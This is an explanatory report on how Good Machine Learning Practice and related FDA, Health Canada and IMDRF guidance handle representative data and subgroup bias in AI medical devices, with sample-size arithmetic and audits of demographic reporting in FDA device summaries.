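# Representative data and bias in AI medical devices under Good Machine Learning Practice

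## What representative data can and cannot guarantee

Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP) is a set of ten non-binding principles for developing medical devices that use artificial intelligence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada, and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published it in October 2021. The third principle in the MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021) is that the data behind a device should represent its intended patient population, the patients it is meant to be used on. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators founded in 2011 (TGA, Australia, *About IMDRF*), issued a revised version as *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025).

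An AI medical device uses AI, in part or in whole, to achieve its medical purpose, which is roughly the definition in IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). A typical example is CAD4TB, a program from the Dutch company Delft Imaging that reads a chest X-ray and returns a score from 0 to 100 for the probability of tuberculosis. A clinic sends everyone who scores above a chosen threshold for a laboratory test. The model inside such a program learns from training data, and its makers measure its accuracy on separate test data. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the device flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag.

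Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that 668 of 691 AI devices on the market by July 2023 had taken this route. The maker must show the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any significant difference in technology must leave it as safe and effective without raising different questions of safety. This standard is comparative, whereas premarket approval, a stricter route, requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness (FDA, *The 510(k) Program*, 2014). A third route, De Novo review, is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device.

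The FDA can ask for clinical data in a 510(k) review, but in 2014 it did so for fewer than 10% of submissions at its Office of Device Evaluation. A different office handled radiology, where most AI devices now are. Comparing a device with a predicate does not by itself require anyone to measure how either device performs in a particular minority.

### Four notions that are easy to run together

A dataset is representative if its patients resemble the intended population in the characteristics that matter for the device. If 5% of that population is Black, about 5% of the dataset should be. Whether there is enough data on a group depends on the number of patients in it, and 5% of a representative sample of 400 is only 20. Demographic reporting means publishing the demographic makeup of the dataset. Equal subgroup performance means that the device errs about equally often in each group, and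 the only way to know whether it does is to measure its error rate in each group.

All four appear in a trial of CAD4TB that Bosman, Ayakaka and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays*. They enrolled consecutive adults with tuberculosis symptoms at health facilities in Lesotho and South Africa, so the sample should look much like the people on whom those facilities would use the software. Women made up 54% of the sample. The paper reports age, sex, HIV status and other characteristics, along with accuracy for each group. At a threshold that yielded an overall sensitivity of 89.8%, the program detected tuberculosis in 94.6% of the women who had it and 79.5% of the men. Specificity was lower for women (57.7%) than for men (80.4%).

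So there was a 15-point gap in sensitivity even in a fairly balanced sample of the right patients. The sample revealed the gap, which is valuable, but test data cannot close it. If the reference diagnoses are correct and the population does not change, the sensitivity measured on a representative test sample should match the average sensitivity in that population, apart from chance variation.

### How many patients a measurement takes

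Bosman and colleagues planned for 1,383 participants, and the arithmetic behind that number shows why subgroups are hard. Only people who have tuberculosis count towards sensitivity. To fix a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, takes

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138$$

people with the disease. If one participant in ten has it, that means about 1,383 participants.

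That is enough for one overall figure. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) applied a closely related formula to each sex separately. They calculated that the trial needed 139 people with tuberculosis, and hence about 1,399 participants, of each sex, or 2,798 in total. The trial analysed 1,232. Its percentages imply that only 44 of the men had tuberculosis, so the 95% interval around the 79.5% sensitivity for men runs from 64.7% to 90.2%. Among people aged 65 and over, the program detected ten of 11 cases, and the interval runs from 58.7% to 99.8%.

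Even 2,798 participants would be too few to show whether the sexes differ by a few points, because when two figures are each uncertain by five points, the difference between them is uncertain by about seven. For a rarer disease, with a prevalence of 1%, finding the same 139 cases would take nearly 14,000 patients of each sex. Walston and colleagues judged 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets probably too small to compare men and women, though they offer the calculation as an illustration, not a general standard.

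Representativeness and adequate numbers can conflict. At a prevalence of 10%, a sample that mirrors the population needs about 28,000 patients to include 1,400 from a minority that makes up 5% of the population. Researchers need far fewer if they oversample, deliberately recruiting the minority beyond its share. Because their sample then no longer mirrors the population, they have to weight the groups back to their true proportions before they quote an overall figure. Oversampling is worthwhile for measuring a group's error rate, because precision depends on the number of patients in the group, not their percentage of the sample. The IMDRF's draft allows for this by suggesting that makers consider sampling strategies and stratification so that the data cover all relevant subgroups.

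### What an overall figure can hide

Even when a study reports only an overall sensitivity, readers can work out how low the sensitivity for one group could be. Walston and colleagues do this for Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial program that reads chest X-rays. Its sensitivity averaged 84% across 27 studies, and women made up an average of 47% of the patients.

Imagine 100 patients who have the disease, 47 of them women. The program misses 16. Nothing in the overall figure reveals who those 16 are, so assign every one of them to the women. It then caught 31 women out of 47, or 66%, and all 53 men. In general, if $S$ is the overall sensitivity and $x$ the group's share, the missed cases are a fraction $1-S$ of all cases, and loading them all onto the group gives it a miss rate of $(1-S)/x$. Its lowest possible sensitivity is therefore

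$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1-S}{x}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. That happens quickly for small groups. Asian patients made up a median of 14% in the datasets that recorded ethnicity. With 14 such patients among the 100 and 16 missed cases to hand out, the program could have missed every one of them and still scored 84%.

Walston and colleagues define $x$ as the group's share of all patients in the dataset, but the derivation counts only patients who have the disease, so $x$ should strictly be the group's share of those patients. The two shares can differ widely. The trial in Lesotho and South Africa allows a check, because Bosman and colleagues published results by group. Their percentages correspond to 14 missed cases out of 137, and the shares and lower bounds below follow from those counts.

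| Group | Share of patients | Share of tuberculosis cases | Lower bound from share of patients | Lower bound from share of cases | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55% | 68% | 81% | 85% | 94.6% |
| Men | 45% | 32% | 77% | 68% | 79.5% |
| Aged 65 or over | 13% | 8% | 22% | 0% | 90.9% |
| Body mass index 25 or more | 33% | 13% | 69% | 22% | 66.7% |

In the last row, heavier patients were a third of the sample but had few of the tuberculosis cases. Their measured sensitivity of 66.7% is below the supposed minimum of 69%, so that minimum is not a valid bound. The bound holds when it is computed from the group's share of cases instead of its share of the sample.

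The row for older patients shows the other limitation. The overall figure is consistent with a sensitivity of zero for this group, but their actual sensitivity was about 91%. The formula describes a worst case in which one group has all the errors and everyone else gets perfect results. It shows how little a reader can infer from an overall figure alone. The result should never be used as an estimate of how a device performs for any group, because the worst case is seldom plausible.

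### Whether more data on a group helps that group

The hope for representative training data is more ambitious than for test data. A model that learns from more women, or more older people, should make fewer mistakes on them, and sometimes it does. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) investigated when this happens. They took models already trained on a random part of a dataset and trained them further on eleven sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Their medical tasks were detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays and classifying skin lesions.

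The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether the further training used only their images or none of them, but the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when that source was missing. Neither a group's scarcity in the original data nor the model's poor initial performance on it reliably predicted whether the group would benefit. Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how far apart the model places the groups in its internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts each image. Where two groups overlap there, learning from one carries over to the other. They prove a limited version of this for the case in which only the model's last layer changes, and they find a correlation in their experiments.

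The experiment shows that extra data from older patients made no difference at the second stage. It does not show that a model can do without a group entirely, because the original models had already been trained on a random sample that included older patients. Alloula and colleagues also cite work in which rebalancing the data brought large improvements. But a maker who adds patients from a poorly served group cannot be sure that the group's results will improve, and has to measure them again.

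### Balanced data with the wrong labels

The best-known case of racial bias in a medical algorithm had little to do with which patients were in the data. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial product that US health systems used to select patients with complex needs for additional help. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those helped from 17.7% to 46.5%.

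The fault lay in the label, the quantity that the model learned to predict. Its developers had used health spending as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the algorithm scored them as healthier than they were. It predicted spending equally well for both races, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out. More data on Black patients would have improved the predictions of their spending without correcting the error. The finding concerned one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses, and Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version. It is therefore not evidence about devices on sale today, but the same type of fault can occur in other models,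 and checking only the composition of a dataset will not reveal it.

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) demonstrates the problem experimentally. The researchers trained models to classify breast density on mammograms and introduced systematic labelling errors for images from particular manufacturers' machines. In one experiment, the errors fell on the largest group. The model's sensitivity in that group was 0.898 when the researchers set its decision threshold on correctly labelled images, but 0.518 when they set it on images with the same biased labels. Sensitivity fell even though this group was the best represented in the data. A developer who had only the biased labels to check against would also have had trouble noticing, because wrong predictions that match those labels look correct.

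A device can also fail for groups that are not defined by age, sex or ethnicity. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tested algorithms that search medical images for clusters of cases on which a model performs badly. The clusters they found had significantly larger performance gaps than the customary demographic groups. Under the IMDRF's draft, data should also cover the relevant equipment and collection sites, which addresses part of this problem. A dataset could match the population demographically and still contain very few images from the type of scanner that a rural hospital owns.

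## What the regulators ask for on sex, ethnicity and age

The third GMLP principle has a heading that states the aim of representative study participants and datasets, followed by one sentence on what makers should do to achieve it and another on why it matters.

### The 2021 wording

Under the first sentence, a maker's plans for collecting data should ensure that the data sufficiently represent the relevant characteristics of the patients, the use of the device and its measurement inputs, such as images from a particular type of scanner. The MHRA's copy gives "age, gender, sex, race, and ethnicity" as examples of patient characteristics. Since these are examples, the maker decides which characteristics are relevant to its device. It can add others and leave out any that are irrelevant, such as sex for software that reads prostate scans.

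The sentence covers the clinical study, the training data and the test data. It also calls for "a sample of adequate size", which refers to the sample as a whole and not to each group in it. The tuberculosis trial in Lesotho and South Africa, for example, analysed 1,232 people but only 44 men with the disease. Under the principle, one could argue that men were "sufficiently represented" because they made up 45% of the sample, or that they were not because so few of them had the disease.

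The second sentence lists four purposes: to manage any bias, to promote appropriate and generalisable performance across the intended population, to assess usability, and to identify circumstances in which the model may underperform. Equal performance is not one of them. A maker that measures and records a lower sensitivity in men has fulfilled the fourth purpose.

The principle contains no minimum number of patients, no test of whether a sample is adequate, and no duty to publish anything. This partly reflects the three regulators' aims. In their introduction, they described the ten principles as a foundation for developing good practice and as areas where the IMDRF and standards organisations could do further work.

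### Two versions of the same sentence

The MHRA and Health Canada copies, both dated 27 October 2021, list "gender" as well as "sex". The FDA's copy, as of early 2025, gives "age, sex, race, and ethnicity" as its examples. The rest of the principle has the same wording in all three.

The FDA's copy is dated October 2021 and has no revision note, so it does not show when or why the versions came to differ. The list consists of examples, so makers can still examine gender, but the FDA's copy omits the word and so does not prompt them to.

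### Subgroups in the other principles

In the 2021 version, the word "subgroups" appears in principles 8 and 9 but not in principle 3. Under principle 8, makers should consider "important subgroups" when they plan their tests. Under principle 9, users should have ready access to the model's performance "for appropriate subgroups" and to the characteristics of the training and test data. Principle 6, on design, is vaguer, referring only to "global and local performance" and to variability in the intended patient populations.

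Principles 8 and 9 do more for equal performance than principle 3 can alone, because a representative dataset reveals a gap only if someone measures performance in each group and reports the result. But the regulators did not define which subgroups are "important" or "appropriate". Principle 9 also concerns a device's users, such as clinicians and patients, so it does not help outside researchers who want to compare several products.

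Principle 5 covers the reference standard, the diagnosis or measurement that developers treat as the truth when they train and test a model. It therefore applies to faulty labels, such as health spending used as a stand-in for illness. In 2021 the regulators asked makers to use the best available methods and to understand the standard's limitations. The 2025 revision adds that makers should document why they chose the standard. Neither version mentions subgroups under this principle, so a maker could follow it with a label that is accurate on average but much less accurate for one group.

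### What the 2025 revision changed

The IMDRF rewrote all ten principles in January 2025. These are the main differences in principle 3:

| Element | October 2021 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Study participants and datasets are representative | Clinical evaluation includes the use of representative datasets |
| What data collection plans do | "should ensure" | "aim to ensure" |
| Examples of patient characteristics | Age, gender, sex, race, ethnicity (no gender in the FDA's copy) | Age, gender, sex, race, ethnicity, geographical location, medical condition |
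| Data covered | Clinical study, training, test | Training, testing, monitoring |
| Bias to manage | "any bias" | "any unintended bias" or dataset drift |
| What to identify | Circumstances where the model may underperform | Circumstances and subgroups where it may underperform, including over time |

The change in the last row is the most valuable. A maker could satisfy the 2021 version without comparing men and women, by reporting that its model does badly on blurred images, because blurring counts as a circumstance. The revision explicitly asks makers to look for subgroups on which the model does badly, and principle 6 now also refers to the intended population "and its subgroups". Adding monitoring data helps too, because a clinic's patients can change after it installs a device. The new examples of location and medical condition cover differences that a list of demographic traits would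 miss.

Other changes weaken the text. A plan that aims to ensure representation satisfies the sentence even if it fails. The original ten principles used "should" only in this one, and the revised ten do not use it at all. The new heading is also easier to satisfy, since a clinical evaluation can include one representative dataset among several that are not. Neither the heading nor the list of data still mentions clinical study participants.

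The revision is better as advice because it gives makers who want to do the job well a fuller description of it, but it is worse as a standard because its softer verb makes it harder to hold a reluctant maker to the text. The change in verb matters little while neither version is binding. It would matter more if a regulator or standards body copied the sentence into a binding document.

### The FDA's draft guidance

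The FDA has been much more specific about what it wants to see when a maker applies to sell a device. One strategy in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued on 7 January 2025, is to collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups "similarly", with race, ethnicity, sex and age as examples. This is closer to a standard of equal performance than anything in GMLP.

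The FDA recommends that makers explain how their training and test data represent the intended population. The explanation should cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, height, weight, disease severity and subtypes, equipment and collection sites. A single site is generally not enough, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. Makers that test on foreign patients should explain how those patients and their medical care compare with those in the United States.

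Makers should also write a plan for analysing subgroups before they test. The plan should generally cover sex, age, race and ethnicity, along with disease variables, sites, equipment and, where relevant, the skill of the user. If a maker intends to make a specific claim about performance in a subgroup, the study needs enough patients from that subgroup to support the claim statistically. Otherwise, the maker need only try to include "reasonable numbers", so that the results have "meaning and context".

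That distinction largely determines how much a subgroup analysis can show. In the earlier example, measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points for each sex required about 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis. A maker can avoid having to recruit that many by making no claim about either sex. The FDA's leniency is reasonable because full statistical power for every combination of age, sex and ethnicity would make many studies too large to run. But "reasonable numbers" has no lower limit, so it is unclear whether the 11 older people with tuberculosis in the African trial would be enough.

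The draft also covers makers that lack demographic information about their patients, which can easily happen with old archives of scans. They should explain why the information is unavailable, why the evaluation is sound without it, and how they have controlled the resulting risks. The FDA accepts that some characteristics may be missing, and notes in its advice on installation that even recorded ones can be misread, because one organisation may use "sex" for sex at birth and another for self-reported sex.

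The FDA warns that a device that performs poorly in a subgroup could be unsafe for those patients, which may affect how broad its intended population can be. This protects patients from a device that does not work for them, but it also gives makers a second way to make their data representative. A company with hardly any data on people over 75 can recruit more of them, or it can exclude them from the intended population. If it excludes them, the remaining data would match the remaining population, but the oldest patients would have no device tested for them.

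For labelling, which includes the instructions that come with a device, the FDA recommends that makers describe:

- the demographic distribution of the data used to develop the model;
- performance across important subgroups, generally including sex, age, race and ethnicity;
- confidence intervals for all performance estimates;
- known limitations, such as a training set with only a few patients who had a rare form of the disease.

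The confidence intervals partly make up for the leniency on sample size, because a reader who sees an interval from 59% to nearly 100% knows that the estimate for that group is very imprecise.

The FDA recommends that the public device summary, a separate document, include demographic information for the training data, the validation data and the population of intended use, so that readers can compare them. The recommended contents do not include subgroup performance. The FDA also suggests, but does not require, that makers add a model card, a short standardised description of a model that includes its performance and limitations.

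None of this guidance is in force. The document is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation", and the FDA notes that even in its final guidance, "should" means recommended, not required, unless the text cites a law or regulation. One law the draft cites requires makers to submit diversity action plans for studies of certain devices. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the FDA had made finalising the draft, then nearly 21 months old, one of its top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

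### Canada's guidance and the joint transparency principles

Health Canada issued a draft of its equivalent guidance in September 2023 and the final version, *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025), in February 2025. It covers the information makers should provide to show that a device is safe and effective. According to the law firm BLG (2025), the evidence must cover a diverse range of patients and take account of sex, gender and other demographic differences.

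Health Canada encourages device makers to use Sex and Gender-Based Analysis Plus, according to the law firm Fasken's *Pre-Market Considerations for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The analysis is the Canadian government's method for examining how sex, gender and other aspects of identity, such as ethnicity and age, change the effects of a policy or product. It treats gender as separate from sex, whereas the FDA's lists of subgroups include sex but not gender.

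Commentators differ on how much force the Canadian guidance has. BLG writes that makers "must" demonstrate compliance with GMLP throughout a product's life. The consultancy RegDesk's *Health Canada Pre-market Guidance for ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes the guidance as non-binding, with no new obligations. The guidance does not itself create a legal duty, but Health Canada asks applicants how they applied GMLP, so a company that wants a licence has good reason to prepare an answer.

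The MHRA, Health Canada and the FDA also issued joint principles on transparency in June 2024. In Health Canada's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the three regulators call it good practice to communicate known gaps in the data, including patient populations poorly represented in the training or clinical datasets. The intended audience is wider than in GMLP's principle 9 and includes patients whose care involves the device, even if they never operate it, and those who pay for care. The regulators offer these principles as "considerations", so the principles do not require manufacturers to disclose gaps.

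### The IMDRF's 2026 draft

The IMDRF's draft framework of 7 April 2026 addresses what a maker should do when it cannot find enough patients from a group, which the earlier principles do not cover. The draft gives specific ethnic groups, Indigenous populations, and rural and remote communities as examples of populations that need particular attention. Makers can combine data from several sources to include more of these patients. Where a regulator allows it, they may also create synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. The IMDRF cautions that synthetic data may be a poor substitute for human data for validating a device.

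Under the draft, a maker that cannot reasonably achieve adequate representation can instead document the limitation, tell users how it might affect performance, and take steps to reduce the risk. The suggested steps are further validation at the places that will use the device, cautious labelling, and additional evidence in proportion to the risk.

Some such provision is necessary, because otherwise a device for a rare disease might never reach anyone. This one is weak because the draft does not define "reasonably" and because of the remedies it offers. Local validation produces new information about the missing group, but cautious labelling only passes the uncertainty on to the clinician. The FDA is stricter about disclosure in its own draft, warning that telling users about a significant risk in a subpopulation may not be an adequate control by itself.

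The fallback is likely to matter most for devices built on general-purpose models, such as large language models that another company has trained. The IMDRF notes that these models' training data typically do not represent the intended patients, even when information about the data is available. It suggests further training on suitable data as one way to narrow the gap. The device maker cannot choose the original training data, so it depends much more on testing.

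The draft favours measuring a device's performance separately for clinically relevant subgroups, where feasible, once the device is on the market. It also says it is "helpful" to decide in advance what would trigger an investigation, and gives significant new performance gaps between subgroups as one example. This is the closest the IMDRF comes to a test of equal performance, although each manufacturer would choose its own threshold.

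The draft's advice for the period before launch is less demanding. It lists factors that influence whether a device's measured performance is acceptable: the seriousness of the condition, the chance that another step in the clinical process will catch an error, and how directly the output leads to treatment. The list does not include differences in performance between groups. A maker could therefore accept a gap between groups before launch, then follow the monitoring advice and investigate a gap of the same size that opens afterwards.

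The IMDRF states that the framework is neither regulation nor guidance. It does not interpret any country's laws, and national regulators may apply some or all of its concepts. A maker with too few Indigenous patients in its data would still have to ask each regulator whether documenting the gap is enough.

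## What device summaries and studies report about patients

A maker's full submission to the FDA is confidential, so outsiders who want to know whose data a device is based on have to start from its public summary. Several research teams have read hundreds of these summaries and counted how many give patients' age, sex, race or ethnicity. Some also counted how many give the device's accuracy for each group.

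### Who was in the data

Few makers published such details before GMLP. The health news outlet STAT looked at 161 AI products that the FDA authorized between 2012 and 2020, as *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* recounts. Public documents gave the number of patients for 73 of them. Of those 73, 13 had a breakdown by gender and seven by race. A separate count covered 151 imaging algorithms cleared between 2008 and 2021, and found participants' demographics for 4% of them, according to AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*

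The usual baseline is a larger audit by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, which covered the summaries of 692 devices authorized between 1995 and 2023. Only 153 summaries (22.1%) included any demographics for the test data, 25 (3.6%) included race or ethnicity, and six (0.9%) included anything on income or social position. The paper is slightly inconsistent on age. Its abstract gives the share of devices without age information as 81.6%, but the results count 134 devices that had it, which leaves 80.6%.

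Lin and colleagues examined almost the same list, 691 devices, and found that only 31 (4.5%) reported demographic characteristics. This is far below the 22.1%, probably because they used a narrower definition. Their results sort all 31 devices by the share of patients from racial or ethnic minorities, so they seem to have counted a summary only if it gave that share. If so, their 4.5% should be compared with the 3.6%, and the two teams' findings roughly agree. Minorities made up less than 20% of the patients for 13 of the 31 devices and more than half for nine.

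Newer summaries report more about patients. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, covered 168 devices from 2024 and found patients' sex in 73 summaries (43.5%), race or ethnicity in 26 (15.5%), and at least one of the two in 77 (45.8%). Their abstract gives 15.5% as the share with "demographic data", but that figure counts only race or ethnicity, so quoting it understates demographic reporting by a factor of about three.

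They also list the percentages device by device. For HeartKey Rhythm, which detects abnormal heart rhythms, women were 16% of the patients and race was unknown for 60%. For a home eye scanner from Notal Vision, at least 95.8% of the patients were White. Disclosing these figures doesn't guarantee a representative sample, but it lets readers ask whether the sample resembles the intended patients. The list also contains errors, such as racial shares for DermaSensor, a skin cancer tool, that add up to 114%.

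For *Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis and Management of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025) checked FDA summaries and journal articles for each of 24 dementia devices, most of which measure the volume of brain structures on scans. For 12 devices, they found nothing about the training or test data in either source. The table shows the number of devices for which they found each item, as reported in HMP Global Learning Network's *Limited Demographic Data Transparency Found in Evidence Supporting FDA-Authorized AI Devices*.

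| | Training data, FDA summaries | Training data, journals | Test data, FDA summaries | Test data, journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any information | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Disease status | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Age | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Sex | 4 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Journals were a much better source of information on test data, except for race and ethnicity, which were almost never reported in any source. Reporting was incomplete for 23 of the 24 devices, with no justification given for any of the 23.

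### Accuracy in each group

Lin and colleagues also counted bias assessments, their term for results that a summary gives separately for subgroups. They found them for 60 of the 691 devices (8.7%). Summaries gave results by sex for 49 devices (7.1% of all 691), by age for 37 (5.4%), by race or ethnicity for 17 (2.5%), by body mass index for five and by skin tone for one.

Many of these results must be imprecise. Among the 323 summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 patients. If half of those patients had the disease and half of that group were women, the sensitivity for women would be based on 75 cases. In the tuberculosis example, about 139 cases were needed to estimate sensitivity to within five percentage points. Only 166 summaries (24.0%) gave an overall sensitivity, so readers cannot calculate the worst-case bound for a group from the other three quarters.

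Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed 903 devices listed by August 2024. Of their summaries, 505 reported a clinical performance study, 218 stated that there had been none, and 180 did not specify. Among the 505, 145 (28.7%) included information on sex subgroups and 117 (23.2%) on age subgroups, or 16.1% and 13.0% of all 903 devices. Counting all 903 is harsh on some makers, since software that only sorts scans into a work list may not need a clinical study. Counting only the 505 leaves out every device with no reported study, which makes subgroup reporting look more common than it is across the field.

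Windecker and colleagues do not make clear whether "information on subgroups" means the number of women studied or how well the device worked on them. They mention baseline demographics in their methods section but treat the figures as performance data in their conclusion. The first reading is more plausible because Lin and colleagues found accuracy by sex for 49 of 691 devices. For the 145 devices Windecker and colleagues counted to have all reported accuracy by sex, about 45% of the 212 additional devices would have had to report it.

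A more recent audit, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026), checked 519 summaries from 2021 to 2025 against the six principles of FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare. It found some evidence on fairness in 130 of them (25.0%). Fairness covers more than accuracy by group, so fewer than 130 may have reported that.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covers the package inserts of all 20 AI radiology products that Japan's national regulator had approved by the end of 2024. None gave results by age, sex or ethnicity. Sixteen described the patients in the main performance test only by their number. Of the other four, three named the country the patients came from, and one, for a program that reads fetal heart scans, noted that the patients were fetuses. Three products had results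 by scanner manufacturer, so makers can break down their results when they choose to. For some products, a breakdown would have meant little because the test was so small. The maker of one lung nodule detector, for example, tested it on 36 cases.

### Children

Evidence on children is more telling, because some summaries show that devices authorized for children were tested only on data from adults. In *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024) found that the FDA had authorized 149 of 876 devices for patients under 18. The test data included children for 28 of the 149 and only adults for 22. For the other 99, they could not tell from the summary whether children were included, sometimes because it gave only an average age.

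Unlike the makers of nearly all the other devices in these audits, the makers of these 22 described their test patients, but those patients did not match the population on the label. A device tested only on adults may still work in children, but the public evidence does not directly show whether it does.

In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) counted 42 devices labelled specifically for ages within 0 to 17. They put another 102 devices, with generic labels such as "all ages", in a separate category. The two categories total 144, close to Brewster's 149, so the teams mostly differ over whether to count generic labels.

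More importantly, they found that 565 of 948 statements of intended use (59.6%) did not mention age. US labelling rules include instructions on age for drugs but not for devices. If a maker does not specify the ages of its intended patients, nobody can check whether the ages in its data are representative.

### Why the audits disagree

| Audit of FDA summaries | Devices | Demographic reporting | Subgroup performance |
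|---|---|---|---|
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692, to 2023 | Any 22.1%, age 19.4%, race or ethnicity 3.6% | Not counted |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | 4.5%, apparently race or ethnicity | Any 8.7%, sex 7.1%, age 5.4%, race or ethnicity 2.5% |
| Brewster and colleagues | 876, to March 2024 | Age 27.6% | Not counted |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | Probably sex 16.1%, age 13.0% | Unclear |
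| Almarie and colleagues | 168, from 2024 only | Sex 43.5%, race or ethnicity 15.5% | Not counted |

The audits' results differ partly because they cover different years. An audit that goes back to 1995 includes old devices with bare summaries, while Almarie and colleagues looked at a single recent year. Differing definitions account for more of the difference. Muralidharan and colleagues accepted information on the race of "tested or intended users", so a summary could count as reporting race without describing any test patients.

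The remaining differences between audits probably reflect the teams' judgement, because they extracted the data largely by hand from documents with no standard layout. Brewster and colleagues found age information for 242 devices, while Muralidharan and colleagues found it for 134 on a list that was 184 devices shorter. If both teams had applied the same rule, 108 of the 184 newer devices (59%) would have had to report age, so a difference in coding is more likely. Gaps of a few percentage points between audits are therefore not meaningful. Still, all three audits that counted race or ethnicity (Muralidharan's, Lin's and Almarie's) found it missing from the great majority of summaries, and the only clear count of summaries that report accuracy by group is below 10%.

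### What published studies add

Hospitals and manufacturers also publish validation studies, which test a finished product on new patients. Walston and colleagues collected 545 such studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Demographics were available in 392 (72%), far more often than in FDA summaries. Only 77 (14%) gave both the number of patients in a demographic group and the product's accuracy for that group, and these covered 52 of the 252 products.

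The drop from demographics to results is steep for each characteristic:

- **Sex:** 366 of the 453 studies that were not confined to one sex gave the patients' sex, and 59 of the 366 gave results by sex.
- **Age:** 79 of the 545 studies divided patients into age groups, and 40 of the 79 also gave results for those groups.
- **Race or ethnicity:** 45 of the 545 studies gave it, and eight of the 45 gave results by it.

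Most of these teams had data on sex but did not publish the comparison. Studies sponsored by the device maker were about as likely to report subgroup results as other studies (odds ratio 1.01), but the interval, from 0.49 to 1.92, is too wide to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

When researchers do publish results for separate patient groups, the results can reveal differences that an overall figure hides. *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* reports on a tool for detecting a weakly pumping heart. Its specificity was 78.3% overall, 81.8% in women, 73.6% in men and 70.7% in patients over 70. Men and older patients would therefore get more false alarms.

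### Did reporting improve after GMLP?

Demographic reporting in FDA summaries has almost certainly improved. STAT found a gender breakdown for 13 of 161 products up to 2020, and Almarie and colleagues found one for 73 of 168 in 2024. Differences in coding are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Reporting of race and ethnicity rose from 3.6% in the baseline audit to 15.5%.

Lin and colleagues also found that reporting of subgroup performance increased, from 11 of 437 devices (2.5%) cleared before 2021 to 49 of 254 (19.3%) cleared later. However, they describe the remaining 80.7% as lacking demographic information, which confuses reporting patients' demographics with reporting performance by subgroup. Another team scored 1,012 summaries of devices authorized up to December 2024 on 17 categories of information about the model and its performance. The average score was 3.3 points, and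 scores rose by 0.88 points after the 2021 principles (95% interval 0.54 to 1.23). This gain is real but small, and the total score does not show whether any of it came from information about patients.

Neither comparison can show that GMLP was responsible for the difference. Lin and colleagues label their later group as 2021 onwards, but it contains 254 devices, while Muralidharan's annual counts show that the FDA authorized 370 between the start of 2021 and the end of the list in 2023. The counts for 2022 and 2023 alone add up to 247, so the later group probably begins near the end of 2021. That would be close to GMLP's publication on 27 October 2021, but too early for the principles to have shaped most of the group's first devices. In 2024, the median device spent 162 days in review. At that pace, a typical device cleared before April 2022 was submitted to the FDA before GMLP was published,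 and its maker had collected the data even earlier.

Comparing two periods also cannot show whether there was a jump in 2021 or a rise already under way. Lin's earlier group spans about 26 years, and any steady improvement over that time would make the later group look better.

The mix of devices also changed. Radiology's share of authorizations rose from 62.1% in 2016–2019 to 85.7% in 2020–2022, then fell to 76.8%, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. If makers in different specialties have different reporting habits, average reporting can change even if no maker changes its practice. Some of Lin's other measures got worse over the same period. The share of devices with safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%, which is hard to reconcile with a general move towards openness.

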